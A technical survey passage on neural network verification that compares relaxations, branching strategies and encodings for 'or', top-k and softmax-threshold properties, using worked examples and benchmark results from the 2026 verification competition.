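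Unlike the triangle relaxation, multi-neuron relaxations enclose several neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that even a weak relaxation of this kind bounds y + ReLU(x − y) exactly on the unit square. It covers the ReLU together with both of the layer's inputs, so it includes the additional constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives an upper bound of 1. They nest the construction to extend the result to the maximum of any number of inputs that vary independently between 0 and 1. But the clauses of a compiled property rarely vary independently, because they all come from the same network, so this result doesn't guarantee exact bounds for them.

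Mao and colleagues also prove that joint relaxations have limits. For any error, however large, there is a ReLU network for which even the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation misses the true minimum by at least that much. Relaxing several layers at a time doesn't remove the problem if those layers make up less than some fixed fraction of the network's depth. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing one amounts to solving the original problem. They checked all their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

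Their argument uses the same geometry as the "or" example. A layer-by-layer relaxation passes on a set containing at least the convex hull of the values a layer can produce, and later layers may reach their lowest value at a point in the hull that no input produces. In the example, at least one of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is always zero, but the convex hull of the pairs includes (0.5, 0.5), where g₁ and g₂ are both −0.5. Enclosing the two hidden neurons jointly therefore still gives a bound of −0.5.

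However, the same paper proves that for any network and any input region with flat sides, there is an equivalent network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. The construction appends layers that clip the output to its true range. This requires knowing that range in advance, so the theorem doesn't help anyone find a good encoding, and the paper says the construction isn't practical.

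These results mean that no single encoding makes branching unnecessary in general. A particular property may still be provable, because a bound only needs to be above zero, not exact.

### Splitting on the comparison

The appended ReLUs are ordinary neurons, so a verifier can branch on them. In a minimum layer, this produces nearly the same cases as a logical solver would. When searching for a violation of "A and B", the solver checks the case where A fails and then the case where B fails. In min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a), the output is b when the ReLU is off and a when it is on, so the verifier also checks one clause in each case, with the extra condition that this clause has the smaller value. In the example with 2 + x₁ and 2 + x₂, the split restores the bound of 1.

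Violating an "or" requires both a < 0 and b < 0, so a logical solver adds both conditions to the formula without splitting into cases. Branching on the ReLU in a maximum layer instead splits the inputs by which clause has the larger value. This split never improves the overall bound if the verifier has already found the best weighting and leaves the hidden neurons' ranges unchanged. The relaxed network still allows the point that produced the old bound, and that point belongs to at least one of the two cases.

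The algebra of β-CROWN shows the same thing. In the case where a ≥ b, the output is a, and the method may subtract a multiple of the condition:

a − β(a − b) = (1 − β)a + βb.

For β between 0 and 1, this gives the same weighted averages as before. In the example with g₁ and g₂, larger values of β only make the bound worse, so both cases stay at −0.5.

The split helps only if the verifier also uses it to narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons. When g₁ ≥ g₂, the true condition on the input is x ≤ 0, but the verifier can derive only x ≤ 1/3 from the relaxed ReLUs. With x in [−1, 1/3], it can use tighter linear bounds for both ReLUs, and if it keeps using the condition g₁ ≥ g₂, the bound rises to 0.25. The other case is symmetrical, so the property is proved.

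The Clip-and-Verify method of Zhou and colleagues narrows the ranges in this way by turning the condition that defines a case into a linear constraint on the input. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, the more thorough version of the method reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, it halved the number of cases, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Narrowing the ranges takes time, so it makes verification faster only if it removes enough cases.

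Another way to narrow the ranges, without splitting anything, is to assume that the property fails and work backwards. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called INVPROP, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. INVPROP adds conditions on the outputs to the bound computation, each with an adjustable non-negative multiplier, and uses them to tighten the ranges of earlier neurons. It repeats the process because tighter ranges in one layer can help tighten those in all the others.

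In the example, a violation requires g₁ < 0 and g₂ < 0. If g₁ < 0, then ReLU(x) is above 1/3. The relaxation caps ReLU(x) at (x + 1)/2, so x must be greater than −1/3. Similarly, g₂ < 0 implies that x is less than 1/3. On the remaining interval, the equal weighting has a lower bound of 0.5, so no violation is possible and the verifier has proved the property without branching.

| Method | Lower bound on max(g₁, g₂) |
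|---|---|
| One clause only (α = 0 or 1) | −2 |
| Best weighting (α = 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Split on the appended ReLU, hidden ranges unchanged | −0.5 |
| Same split, hidden ranges narrowed once | 0.25 |
| No split, ranges narrowed by assuming a violation | 0.5, where a violation was still possible |
| Input split at x = 0 | 1 |
| True minimum | 1 |

A verifier that narrows the input in this way must treat "or" and "and" differently. A counterexample to an "or" violates every clause, so the verifier can discard any input for which it has already proved one clause. A counterexample to an "and" may violate only one clause, so each clause needs its own set of remaining inputs. Combining those sets as for an "or" could discard a real counterexample. Zhou and colleagues compute one linear bound for each clause of an "and" and process the bounds together on the GPU, which still allows the sets to be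 kept separate.

With enough branching, the method becomes complete again. Once the verifier has fixed every hidden ReLU as on or off, the network is linear in each case, so the pairs (a, b) form a convex set and one weighting is enough. A plain "or" therefore never requires a split on the appended ReLUs, although a branching rule may still split on them unnecessarily. A minimum layer may require such splits. With k clauses, k cases are enough if the verifier starts with the outermost comparison and ignores ReLUs that no longer affect the output. In a worse order, it may have to check as many as 2ᵏ⁻¹ cases.

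The hidden neurons usually add far more cases than the property does. Mao and colleagues show that a joint relaxation never needs more cases in the worst case than one that treats each neuron separately, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to bound, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu benchmark still uses the ten original properties, including the two that Reluplex struggled with. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Hardware has improved greatly since 2017, so these results don't allow a fair comparison between methods, but they show that current tools can handle an "or" in the property on networks of this size.

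The YOLO benchmark has a much larger "or". Its network is a simplified object detector that divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in total. The property requires at least one box to keep detecting the same object, with confidence above a threshold, under any small change to the image. Different boxes may detect the object on different inputs, so it may be impossible to prove this for any single box. Ladner and colleagues report the following results.

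| Tool | YOLO properties proved, of 72 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 |
| Vibecheck | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 |
| PyRAT | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 8 |

No tool found a counterexample, so all 72 properties may be true. SuperSimple, which never branches, proved only 11%, while the best tool proved 92%. This fits the analysis above, where one fixed weighting often fails and branching compensates, but as in the overall results, branching may not explain the whole gap. The network may also be unusually easy to verify, since its designers trained it against adversarial inputs and penalised large weights or activations with an ℓ₁ term.

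In the SAT ReLU benchmark, the network itself encodes a logical formula. Each of the 100 instances starts from a random 3-SAT formula, which is a set of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Half of them are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden ReLUs and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input to the network gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

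To encode a Boolean formula, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Subtracting the values for all clauses from 1 gives y₁, which equals 1 only if every clause holds. For each variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the sum over all variables, y₂, is positive if any input is fractional. Proving the formula unsatisfiable then means proving "y₁ < 1 or y₂ > 0" for every input.

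A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot prove this without branching. If every variable is 0.5, the input to each clause's ReLU is −0.5, so no clause counts as failed and y₁ is 1. The upper line for ReLU(2x − 1) is x, so the relaxation also allows y₂ to be 0. Both conditions for a counterexample then hold in the relaxed network for any formula.

Four tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, nevertheless solved all 100 instances. PyRAT found all 50 satisfying assignments and proved 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas. NNV and n2v also found every satisfying assignment but proved no formula unsatisfiable. Branching can therefore recover a formula's logic, at least at this size, though dedicated SAT solvers routinely handle random formulas this large.

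Without branching, SuperSimple correctly reported 31 of this benchmark's formulas as unsatisfiable. This should be impossible in exact arithmetic if the networks follow the construction above. The organisers also penalised 14 of its answers. The most likely cause is rounding, because the relaxed network meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly on the boundary, where a small numerical error can turn a bound of zero into a positive one. If so, some of the 31 correct answers were not backed by valid proofs.

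None of these results directly compares the two ways of handling a formula. That would require running one verifier on the same properties twice, once with the formula compiled into layers and once clause by clause, and no such experiment appears to have been published. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, compiles each network and its specification into a single model. It proved 254 properties, but the organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Its developer attributes the poor performance partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples, and the tool relied on plain interval bounds, so its results provide little evidence about compilation.

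The closest available test is by Kotha and colleagues, who ran α,β-CROWN with and without the assumption that the property fails. On the YOLO benchmark, adding the assumption let the verifier solve six problems that had previously timed out. For an "or" over many boxes, the assumption means that every box fails at once, which is the set of conditions a logical solver would start from.

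## Top-k conditions

Some classifiers return a short list of answers instead of one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, mention apps that identify products or medicinal herbs from a photograph, where an attacker might push the right answer off the list. The property to verify is that the score of class y stays among the k highest for every allowed input. The condition combines "and" with "or", because up to k − 1 competitors may beat y, and which ones do can vary with the input.

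### The k-th smallest margin

With K classes, y has K − 1 margins, one for each competitor. The score of y is among the k highest exactly when at most k − 1 of these margins are negative. The compiled property is therefore that the k-th smallest margin is never negative. As before, ties count in y's favour.

For k = 1, the k-th smallest margin is the smallest of all, so y must beat every competitor and the property is an "and" of the comparisons. For k = K − 1, it is the largest margin, so y must beat at least one competitor and the property is an "or". The ACAS Xu requirement that a strong left turn never has the lowest of five scores is therefore a top-4 condition. For any k above 1, the permitted outputs do not form a convex region, so a specification matrix cannot express the property.

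Top-k robustness sounds similar but is much easier to express. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier as top-k robust at an input if small changes to the input never alter the set of its k highest-scoring classes. Each class in the set must therefore still score higher than every class outside it, which gives k(K − k) inequalities for K classes, all of which must hold. With ten classes and k = 2, the encoding needs 16 rows and no extra ReLUs.

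A classifier can be top-1 robust without being top-2 robust, for example if class 1 always ranks first but classes 2 and 3 can swap places. Leino and Fredrikson wanted a condition that gets easier to satisfy as k grows, like ordinary top-k accuracy, so they defined relaxed top-k robustness. For k = 5, it requires at least one of the sets of the top one, two, three, four or five classes to stay the same. They preferred sets to a single class y because nobody knows the true class of a new image, and any class in the set might be the right one.

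The formula for relaxed top-k robustness lets the size of the unchanged set of top classes vary from one perturbed input to another, whereas the explanation and the certificate use one size for the whole neighbourhood. Suppose the original ranking is 1, 2, 3, one perturbation swaps the first two classes and another swaps the last two. The first leaves the top-2 set unchanged and the second leaves the top-1 set unchanged. This satisfies the formula for relaxed top-2 robustness, although neither set stays unchanged under both perturbations. A certificate for the stricter version is also valid for the formula. It also guarantees that the originally top-ranked class stays in the top k, but that class can stay in the top k even when the stricter version fails.

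### Four encodings

The simplest encoding outputs all K − 1 margins as separate rows, and the verifier counts how many have a negative lower bound. If at most k − 1 do, y stays in the top k. This check is stronger than necessary, because it requires the same K − k competitors never to beat y on any input, whereas the top-k condition allows them to differ between inputs.

A second encoding requires y to beat at least one member of every group of k competitors. The translation is exact because, if y dropped out of the top k, some group of k competitors would all beat it. The condition on each group is an "or", and the verifier can use a separate weighting for each group. The drawback is that the number of groups grows quickly, from 36 for ten classes and k = 2 to about 8.2 trillion for a thousand classes and k = 5.

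Sorting avoids this explosion. A comparator returns two numbers a and b in order. It needs only one ReLU, because the maximum is b + ReLU(a − b) and the minimum is a − ReLU(a − b). The first pass of comparators through the list isolates the smallest margin, the second isolates the next smallest, and the k-th produces the required output. This selection network is exact too, but it contains minimum operations, which can lose precision under relaxation. Loose ranges from earlier comparators also carry over to later ones.

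The fourth encoding replaces the property with a stronger one, that the k smallest margins have a non-negative sum. If k numbers have a non-negative sum, the largest of them cannot be negative, and here the largest is the k-th smallest margin. Call the sum s. Computing it doesn't require sorting, because

s = max over t of [kt − Σ ReLU(t − mⱼ)],

where mⱼ is the margin over competitor j and the sum runs over all competitors. To see why, take any number t. Each ReLU(t − mⱼ) is at least t − mⱼ and never negative, so the ReLUs add up to at least the total of t − mⱼ over the k smallest margins. That total is kt − s, so the expression in brackets never exceeds s. If t equals the k-th smallest margin, the k smallest margins contribute exactly t − mⱼ each and the others contribute nothing, so the expression equals s.

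Any fixed t gives a valid lower bound on s with one ReLU per competitor, so the verifier doesn't have to compute the maximum over t. It can use a new t for each branch.

| Encoding | Meaning | 10 classes, k = 2 | 1,000 classes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Stronger | 9 rows | 999 rows |
| One "or" per group | Exact | 36 rows, 1 ReLU each | 8.2 trillion rows, 4 ReLUs each |
| Selection network | Exact | 1 row, 15 ReLUs | 1 row, 4,980 ReLUs |
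| Sum of the k smallest | Stronger | 1 row, 9 ReLUs | 1 row, 999 ReLUs |

The sum is non-negative exactly when every group of k margins has a non-negative sum, so it amounts to giving all members of every group equal weight.

Counting can also make it practical to check the groups. Once the verifier has proved that y always beats a competitor, every group containing that competitor needs no further check. When k is 5, 56 groups remain if counting leaves eight of 999 competitors undecided, and 15,504 remain if it leaves 20.

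### An example with four classes

Let x range over [−1, 1]. Class y always scores 0.1, and its three competitors score x, −x and −1.9. The margins are

m₁ = 0.1 − x, m₂ = 0.1 + x and m₃ = 2.

The first competitor beats y on most of the right half, and the second on most of the left half. They never both beat y at the same point, so y is always in the top two. The second-smallest margin is 0.1 + |x|, whose minimum is 0.1.

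Counting gives lower bounds of −0.9, −0.9 and 2, so two competitors might beat y, and the method certifies only the top three. Grouping succeeds because the average of m₁ and m₂ is always 0.1, and both other pairs include the third competitor, which never beats y. The selection network also gives 0.1 if the verifier searches for intermediate slopes. For the sum, t = 1.5 keeps the first two ReLUs always on and the third always off, so the verifier needs no relaxation and the expression reduces to m₁ + m₂ = 0.2.

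Small changes to the example reverse some of these results. Raising the third competitor's score to −0.4 makes m₃ = 0.5, and y is still always in the top two. But at x = 1 the margins are −0.9, 0.5 and 1.1. The two smallest add up to −0.4, so the sum condition is false and no verifier can prove it.

The selection network can fail where counting succeeds. Suppose instead that the three margins vary independently between 0.5 and 2.5, so that y always ranks first. Counting proves this, but the selection network cannot prove even that y stays in the top two. The last row of the table gives half the sum of the two smallest margins, because this average never exceeds the second-smallest margin. The bounds use the best slopes and no branching.

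| Lower bound on the second-smallest margin | m₃ = 2 | m₃ = 0.5 | Independent margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Counting | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| One "or" per pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Selection network | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.59 |
| Half the sum | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The pairs give the tightest bounds, but they are not always enough. If the first two margins are g₁ and g₂ from the previous section, even the best weighting gives a bound of −0.5, so the verifier has to branch or narrow the ranges.

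### What branching can and cannot recover

Counting works on the example if the input range is split at x = 0. The first competitor never beats y on the left half, and the second never does on the right half, so at most one competitor is undecided on each half. Splitting works in general if y stays in the top k without ties. The K − k margins that are positive at one point remain positive nearby, so counting succeeds on small enough boxes. With many inputs, however, the number of boxes may again be unmanageable.

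Branching cannot make the sum test succeed when m₃ = 0.5, because the stronger condition it checks fails at x = 1, and one case will contain that input however the inputs are split. A verifier can instead set aside r competitors, treating them as if they always beat y, and prove that y stays in the top k − r among the rest. For example, suppose k = 2 and the margins are always −5, 1 and 1. The two smallest add up to −4, although y is always second. Setting aside the first competitor leaves a smallest margin of 1, which proves the property.

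### Certificates from voting, smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

The clearest comparison between counting and taking a sum comes from defences against patch attacks, in which the attacker can change every pixel inside a small square. The defence runs a classifier on many copies of the image, each with all but a narrow strip hidden, counts each prediction as a vote, and ranks the labels by their votes. A patch can affect only the copies whose visible strips it overlaps, which limits how many votes the attacker can change.

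Zhou, Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with 17 copies, of which nine vote "panda", four "dog" and four "cat". A patch overlaps three of the "panda" copies, leaving six safe votes. PatchGuard, an older defence, compares the labels in pairs. Three extra votes could raise either "dog" or "cat" to seven, so PatchGuard certifies only that "panda" stays in the top three. But the attacker has only three votes in total and would need four to bring both labels level with "panda". CostCert, the defence Zhou, Wang and colleagues built, checks this total and so certifies that "panda" stays in the top two.

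They ran both tests on the same votes for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures below are the percentages of images with a certified answer when the patch covers 3% of the image. The counting test is PatchGuard's test without its additional masking step.

| Certified accuracy | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-4 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 37.0% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 46.4% | 47.2% |
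| CostCert | 37.0% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 64.0% |

The classifier and the votes are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the test. Masking raises PatchGuard's top-5 figure to 58.3%, but lowers its ordinary top-5 accuracy from 87.7% to 84.4%. With larger patches, counting fails. In 2,365 images, all 224 copies voted for the correct label, and a patch 96 pixels wide could affect 114 of those votes. The correct label would keep only 110, so any competitor that received all 114 would overtake it. Counting therefore gives only the trivial top-1,000 guarantee. CostCert certifies the top two, because raising two competitors to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, more than the patch can affect.

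Zhou, Wang and colleagues prove that CostCert certifies every image that counting certifies. The proof relies on all competitors sharing a fixed number of votes, and on leaving out competitors that are already ahead. The scores of an ordinary network do not share a fixed total, so the result does not apply to the sum of margins.

Randomized smoothing uses a similar average. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and ranks labels by how often they come up. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) certifies that a label stays in the top k by comparing its worst-case probability with those of its k strongest rivals. The comparison averages over all k rivals or leaves out the strongest few, whichever gives the best guarantee. Leaving out all but the weakest rival corresponds to counting. The paper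 also proves that no method can certify a larger radius from the same probability bounds without further assumptions about the classifier.

On ImageNet, 46.6% of images were certified for the top one, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five, against changes with a Euclidean length below 0.5. Each certificate uses 100,000 noisy samples and holds with at least 99.9% confidence. The certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

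Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the approach to attacks that change a few pixels arbitrarily. They stated the property in terms of groups of k labels, as in the second encoding, and used averages to avoid enumerating the groups. They certified 69.2% of ImageNet images for the top three labels when an attacker can change five pixels, compared with 9.0% for a conversion of the 2019 certificates. The comparison is weak evidence about encodings, because the new method also replaced Gaussian noise with random deletion of pixels, which suits this attack better.

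Leino and Fredrikson certify the network directly. They use Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast the difference between two scores can change, to compute a worst-case margin for each pair of classes. For each set size, they take the smallest margin between a class inside the set and one outside it, then the largest of these values over all permitted sizes. The minimum and maximum need no relaxation because they apply to bounds that have already been computed. The network also has an extra output that has the highest score when the certificate fails, and the classifier then declines to answer.

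The experiments used separate networks trained for ordinary and relaxed robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is in a certified set.

| Dataset | Ordinary robustness | Relaxed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, 10 classes | 74.9% | 90.8% (up to 3 classes) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 28.1% | 36.0% (up to 5) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 22.4% | 27.7% (up to 5) |

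EuroSAT consists of satellite images, and a road through farmland may reasonably belong to two classes. The ordinary network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those. Part of the improvement comes from the easier criterion. Leino and Fredrikson also found some evidence that the relaxed training objective itself helps, since on CIFAR-100 the relaxed network gave a top-1 guarantee for 5% of the images that the ordinary one had rejected.

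### Top-k properties in neural network verifiers

Apart from special cases such as the ACAS Xu property, there appear to be no published results for bound-propagation verifiers on top-k conditions, and no standard benchmark. The usual problem statement is too narrow for most such conditions. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), for instance, assumes a linear output property that fits into one additional affine layer. The comparison of encodings above is therefore based on small calculations, and nobody seems to have tested it on large networks.

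The closest experiment is in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020). It used mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, to check whether the class that one network scores highest is always among the k highest-scoring classes of a compressed version. Variables restricted to 0 and 1 select the k highest scores, and the solver looks for the input on which the required class falls furthest below the k-th highest. The encoding is exact, apart from a small tolerance that ensures the first network has a single highest-scoring class. To narrow the search, the paper also bounds the k-th highest score by the k-th highest of the individual bounds, which is the same as counting when applied to margins.

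The networks had only 64 inputs and ten classes, and the original network had 48 ReLUs. For several groups of similar digits, Kleine Büning and colleagues searched for the largest region around the group's centre on which the property held. For k = 1, this took between one and 30 minutes. For k = 2, the solver had found only upper and lower limits on the region's size after three hours. The k = 2 property was harder to verify even though it is weaker, and the number of whole-number variables seemed to affect the running time most. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) describe a later method that can check whether the two networks' outputs differ by less than a tolerance or whether both choose the same top class. It does not cover larger values of k.

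## Softmax confidence thresholds

Top-k conditions depend only on how the scores rank. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, preserves that ranking (*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, 2026), so a verifier can ignore it. The verifier must account for softmax when a property sets a threshold on a probability. For example, a hospital may let a network sort scans without a doctor's review only if its confidence stays above 90%. Two networks can rank the classes identically but differ on whether they meet that requirement.

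### From a probability to a sum of exponentials

The softmax gives class y the probability

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y)),

where the first sum runs over all classes and the second only over the competitors. Rearranging shows that p_y ≥ τ exactly when

Σ exp(z_j − z_y) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ.

The compiled property is the right-hand side minus the left. Computing it requires a linear layer for the differences, a layer of exponentials and a sum. The translation is exact for any τ between 0 and 1, even when there are ties.

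With two classes, the sum has only one term, and taking logarithms turns the condition into z_y − z_j ≥ log(τ/(1 − τ)). This requires z_y to exceed z_j by at least a fixed margin, 2.20 for τ = 0.9, so one row of a specification matrix expresses it exactly.

With K classes, linear rows can give only a necessary condition and a separate sufficient one. Every margin must reach log(τ/(1 − τ)), because no single exponential may exceed (1 − τ)/τ. If every margin reaches log((K − 1)τ/(1 − τ)), each of the K − 1 exponentials is small enough to keep their sum within that limit. For ten classes and τ = 0.9, the two thresholds are 2.20 and 4.39. The property fails if the smallest margin is below 2.20, holds if it is at least 4.39, and is undecided in between.

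A verifier can narrow this gap without new layers by bounding each margin separately and adding up the exponentials of the negated bounds. Suppose one margin is at least 2.5 and the other eight are at least 6. The exponentials add up to at most 0.102, which is below the limit of 0.111, so the confidence is always above 90%. This works well when only one other class scores close to the top class, but badly when several do so on different inputs, because the sum then combines worst cases that never occur together.

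### Appending the exponentials

Suppose a network has three classes and one input x in [−1, 1], and class y must have a softmax confidence of at least 0.7. The other two classes' scores, minus the score of y, are −3 + 2x and −3 − 2x. The smallest margin of y over either class is therefore 1. The property requires a margin of at least 0.85, but only a margin of 1.54 or more guarantees it, so linear rows cannot decide this case even with exact bounds.

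Both differences range from −5 to −1. If the verifier treats them separately, each exponential can be as high as exp(−1) = 0.368. The sum can then reach 0.736, which gives a confidence of only 0.576.

A linear relaxation bounds each exponential by a linear function of x. The exponential function is convex, so on any range it never rises above its chord, the straight line between its two end points. The chords for the two exponentials are about 0.187 + 0.181x and 0.187 − 0.181x. When the verifier adds them, the x terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of 0.375 on the sum. This is below the limit of 0.429 and gives a confidence of at least 0.727, which proves the property. The bound is exact because the sum is largest at x = 1 and x = −1, where both chords touch their curves.

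This depends on the example. With two inputs in [−1, 1] and the differences −3 + x₁ + x₂ and −3 + x₁ − x₂, the ranges are the same as before. At the worst input, x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first difference is −1 but the second is −3. That is the middle of its range, where the chord is far above the curve. The true minimum confidence is 0.705, but the bound is 0.643, so the verifier cannot prove the property without branching.

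| Lower bound on the confidence | One input | Two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Linear bounds on the whole softmax | 0.726 | 0.622 |
| Linear bounds on the exponentials only | 0.727 | 0.643 |
| True minimum | 0.727 | 0.705 |

The appended layers in the second row compute more than the property needs. They compute the probability and then subtract τ, so the verifier must also relax the division, which loses precision. Comparing the sum with (1 − τ)/τ is equivalent and avoids this loss.

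α-CROWN cannot improve the chord, since every other line above the curve is at least as high throughout the range. Branching can. On a range of width w that ends at u, the chord exceeds the exponential by at most exp(u)w²/8, so halving the range reduces this limit to a quarter or less. In the example with two inputs, cutting each input's range into four equal parts gives 16 boxes, and the bound passes on all of them. The verifier has to split the inputs or the exponential's own range, because an exponential has no "on" and "off" states that would make it linear. If the lowest confidence is strictly above τ, small enough boxes eventually prove it, although there may again be too many of them.

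It is easier to prove that confidence stays low, as an engineer may want for meaningless images. The sum must now stay above a limit, so the verifier needs lines below the exponential, and every tangent is one. It can choose where the tangent touches, as α-CROWN chooses slopes. If the scores are linear in the input, tangents at the input with the smallest sum give an exact bound, because a convex function never falls below its tangents. In the one-input example, these tangents give an upper bound of 0.909 on the confidence, which is the true maximum, whereas separate ranges give 0.987. When the scores come from a network with unstable ReLUs, the error from relaxing those ReLUs remains.

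### Other properties of the probabilities

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, extended the approach from single probabilities to weighted sums of them. Their main softmax property concerns how serious a classifier's mistakes are. Each wrong label j has a distance d_j from the true one, so that mistaking a car for a truck counts less than mistaking it for a cat. The expected distance, Σ p_j d_j, must not exceed a threshold ε. Multiplying by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, turns this into

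Σ exp(z_j)(d_j − ε) ≤ 0.

A confidence threshold is the special case in which every wrong label has distance 1 and ε = 1 − τ. Qin and colleagues bound each exponential above by its chord and below by its tangents, relax each ReLU with Ehlers's triangle, and solve the result as one linear program. They call a property "convex-relaxable" if there is an efficiently computable convex set that contains every possible combination of input, output and property value.

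Their formula is exact, but it uses exponentials of the raw scores, and relaxing these can give much looser bounds than relaxing exponentials of score differences. Suppose z_y = 4h and the only competitor scores 4h − 3, with h between 0 and 1. The margin is always 3, so one linear row proves a confidence of 0.9. In the form with raw scores, the left-hand side of the inequality is always negative, but the relaxation allows it to reach 0.52, so the relaxation alone can't prove the same threshold. Subtracting z_y before taking exponentials removes the problem because, as with classification margins, it cancels what the scores have in common before the verifier relaxes anything.

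Qin and colleagues tested the expected distance on CIFAR-10, with distances from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The network had 860,000 parameters and had already been trained for verifiable robustness. For each test image, they tried to prove the property for all small changes to the pixels and searched for a counterexample using gradient steps from 20 random starting points. For changes of up to 6/255 per pixel, fewer than 0.9% of the images had neither a proof nor a counterexample. The linear program took roughly 3 to 10 seconds per image.

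The threshold makes this result less impressive than it looks. The largest distance in the table is 0.28, which is the distance for several pairs, including aeroplane and cat, and ε was 0.23. A network could therefore give an aeroplane an 80% probability of being a cat and still satisfy the property.

Products of probabilities are harder to verify. Another experiment concerned the expected error when a system adds several handwritten digits, a calculation that multiplies the probabilities for the individual digits. At 2/255, 4.2% of cases were undecided for two digits, 14.1% for three and 26.1% for four. At 6/255, the shares were 19.9%, 49.7% and 51.8%. These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives lower figures for two digits, less than 1.5% at 2/255 and about 13% at 6/255.

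They also tried to prove that a digit classifier's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, never falls below 0.1. At 2/255, 19.9% of cases were undecided, and at 6/255, close to 44% were. The paper's rewritten formula changes the property's meaning because it omits a factor of Σ exp(z_j) in front of the logarithm. If two classes both score 5, they are equally likely and the entropy is 0.69, but the printed expression counts this as a violation. If the code used the same expression, the entropy results are for a different property.

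### Tighter bounds on the softmax

Some properties need the probabilities themselves, for instance when several networks' probabilities are averaged. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derived bounds for this purpose. If u_j is the highest value of z_j − z_y, separate ranges give

p_y ≥ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(u_j)),

which is the 0.576 of the example. Their improved bound replaces each exp(u_j) with the chord at the current scores and leaves the division exact. This gives 0.727, compared with 0.726 from the older method of putting a straight line around every step.

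For the upper bound, they write the probability as the exponential of −log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y)) and put a chord on the outer exponential. They prove that this is always at least as tight as putting the chord on the division. In the example, the chord on the exponential gives an upper bound of 0.924, and the chord on the division gives 0.938. Both are looser than the 0.909 that a verifier gets by stopping at the sum, so the extra step still loses precision.

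Wei and colleagues applied the bounds to groups of five networks with averaged predictions. On the first 100 MNIST test images, they bounded the worst value of the negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label). The geometric mean of that probability was 90% on unchanged images. When each pixel could change by up to 2/256, the older linear bounds guaranteed a mean of 76.7% and the best new bounds 77.8%. At 4/256, they guaranteed 48.4% and 50.2%. A general-purpose convex solver took about 92 seconds per image with the new bounds and 11 seconds with the old ones.

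The gains were much larger in transformers, whose attention layers use a softmax between other layers to decide how much each part of the input counts. Wei and colleagues used tangent planes to their bounds, which fit into CROWN. On 500 MNIST images with changes of 5/256, the verified share rose from 30.0% to 71.6% for a medium-sized network and from 13.0% to 41.2% for a large one. They think the older method loses more precision because it makes a linear approximation at every step, so its errors accumulate, whereas theirs makes only one.

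*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows which part of the remaining error is avoidable. It computes the exact minimum of any weighted sum of softmax probabilities when each score has its own range. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the weighted sum in only one direction, so the minimum occurs with each score at either the top or bottom of its range. For K scores, sorting the weights reduces the number of combinations to check from 2ᴷ to K + 1. The paper also proves that no method using only the ranges can give a tighter bound.

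For a plain confidence threshold, the worst case is when y has its lowest score and every competitor has its highest. With y's score fixed at 0 in the three-class example, this combination again gives 0.576. The improvement to 0.727 must therefore come from the shared dependence on x rather than from a better treatment of the softmax. For the expected distance of Qin and colleagues, the same algorithm finds the worst case over the score ranges without a linear program.

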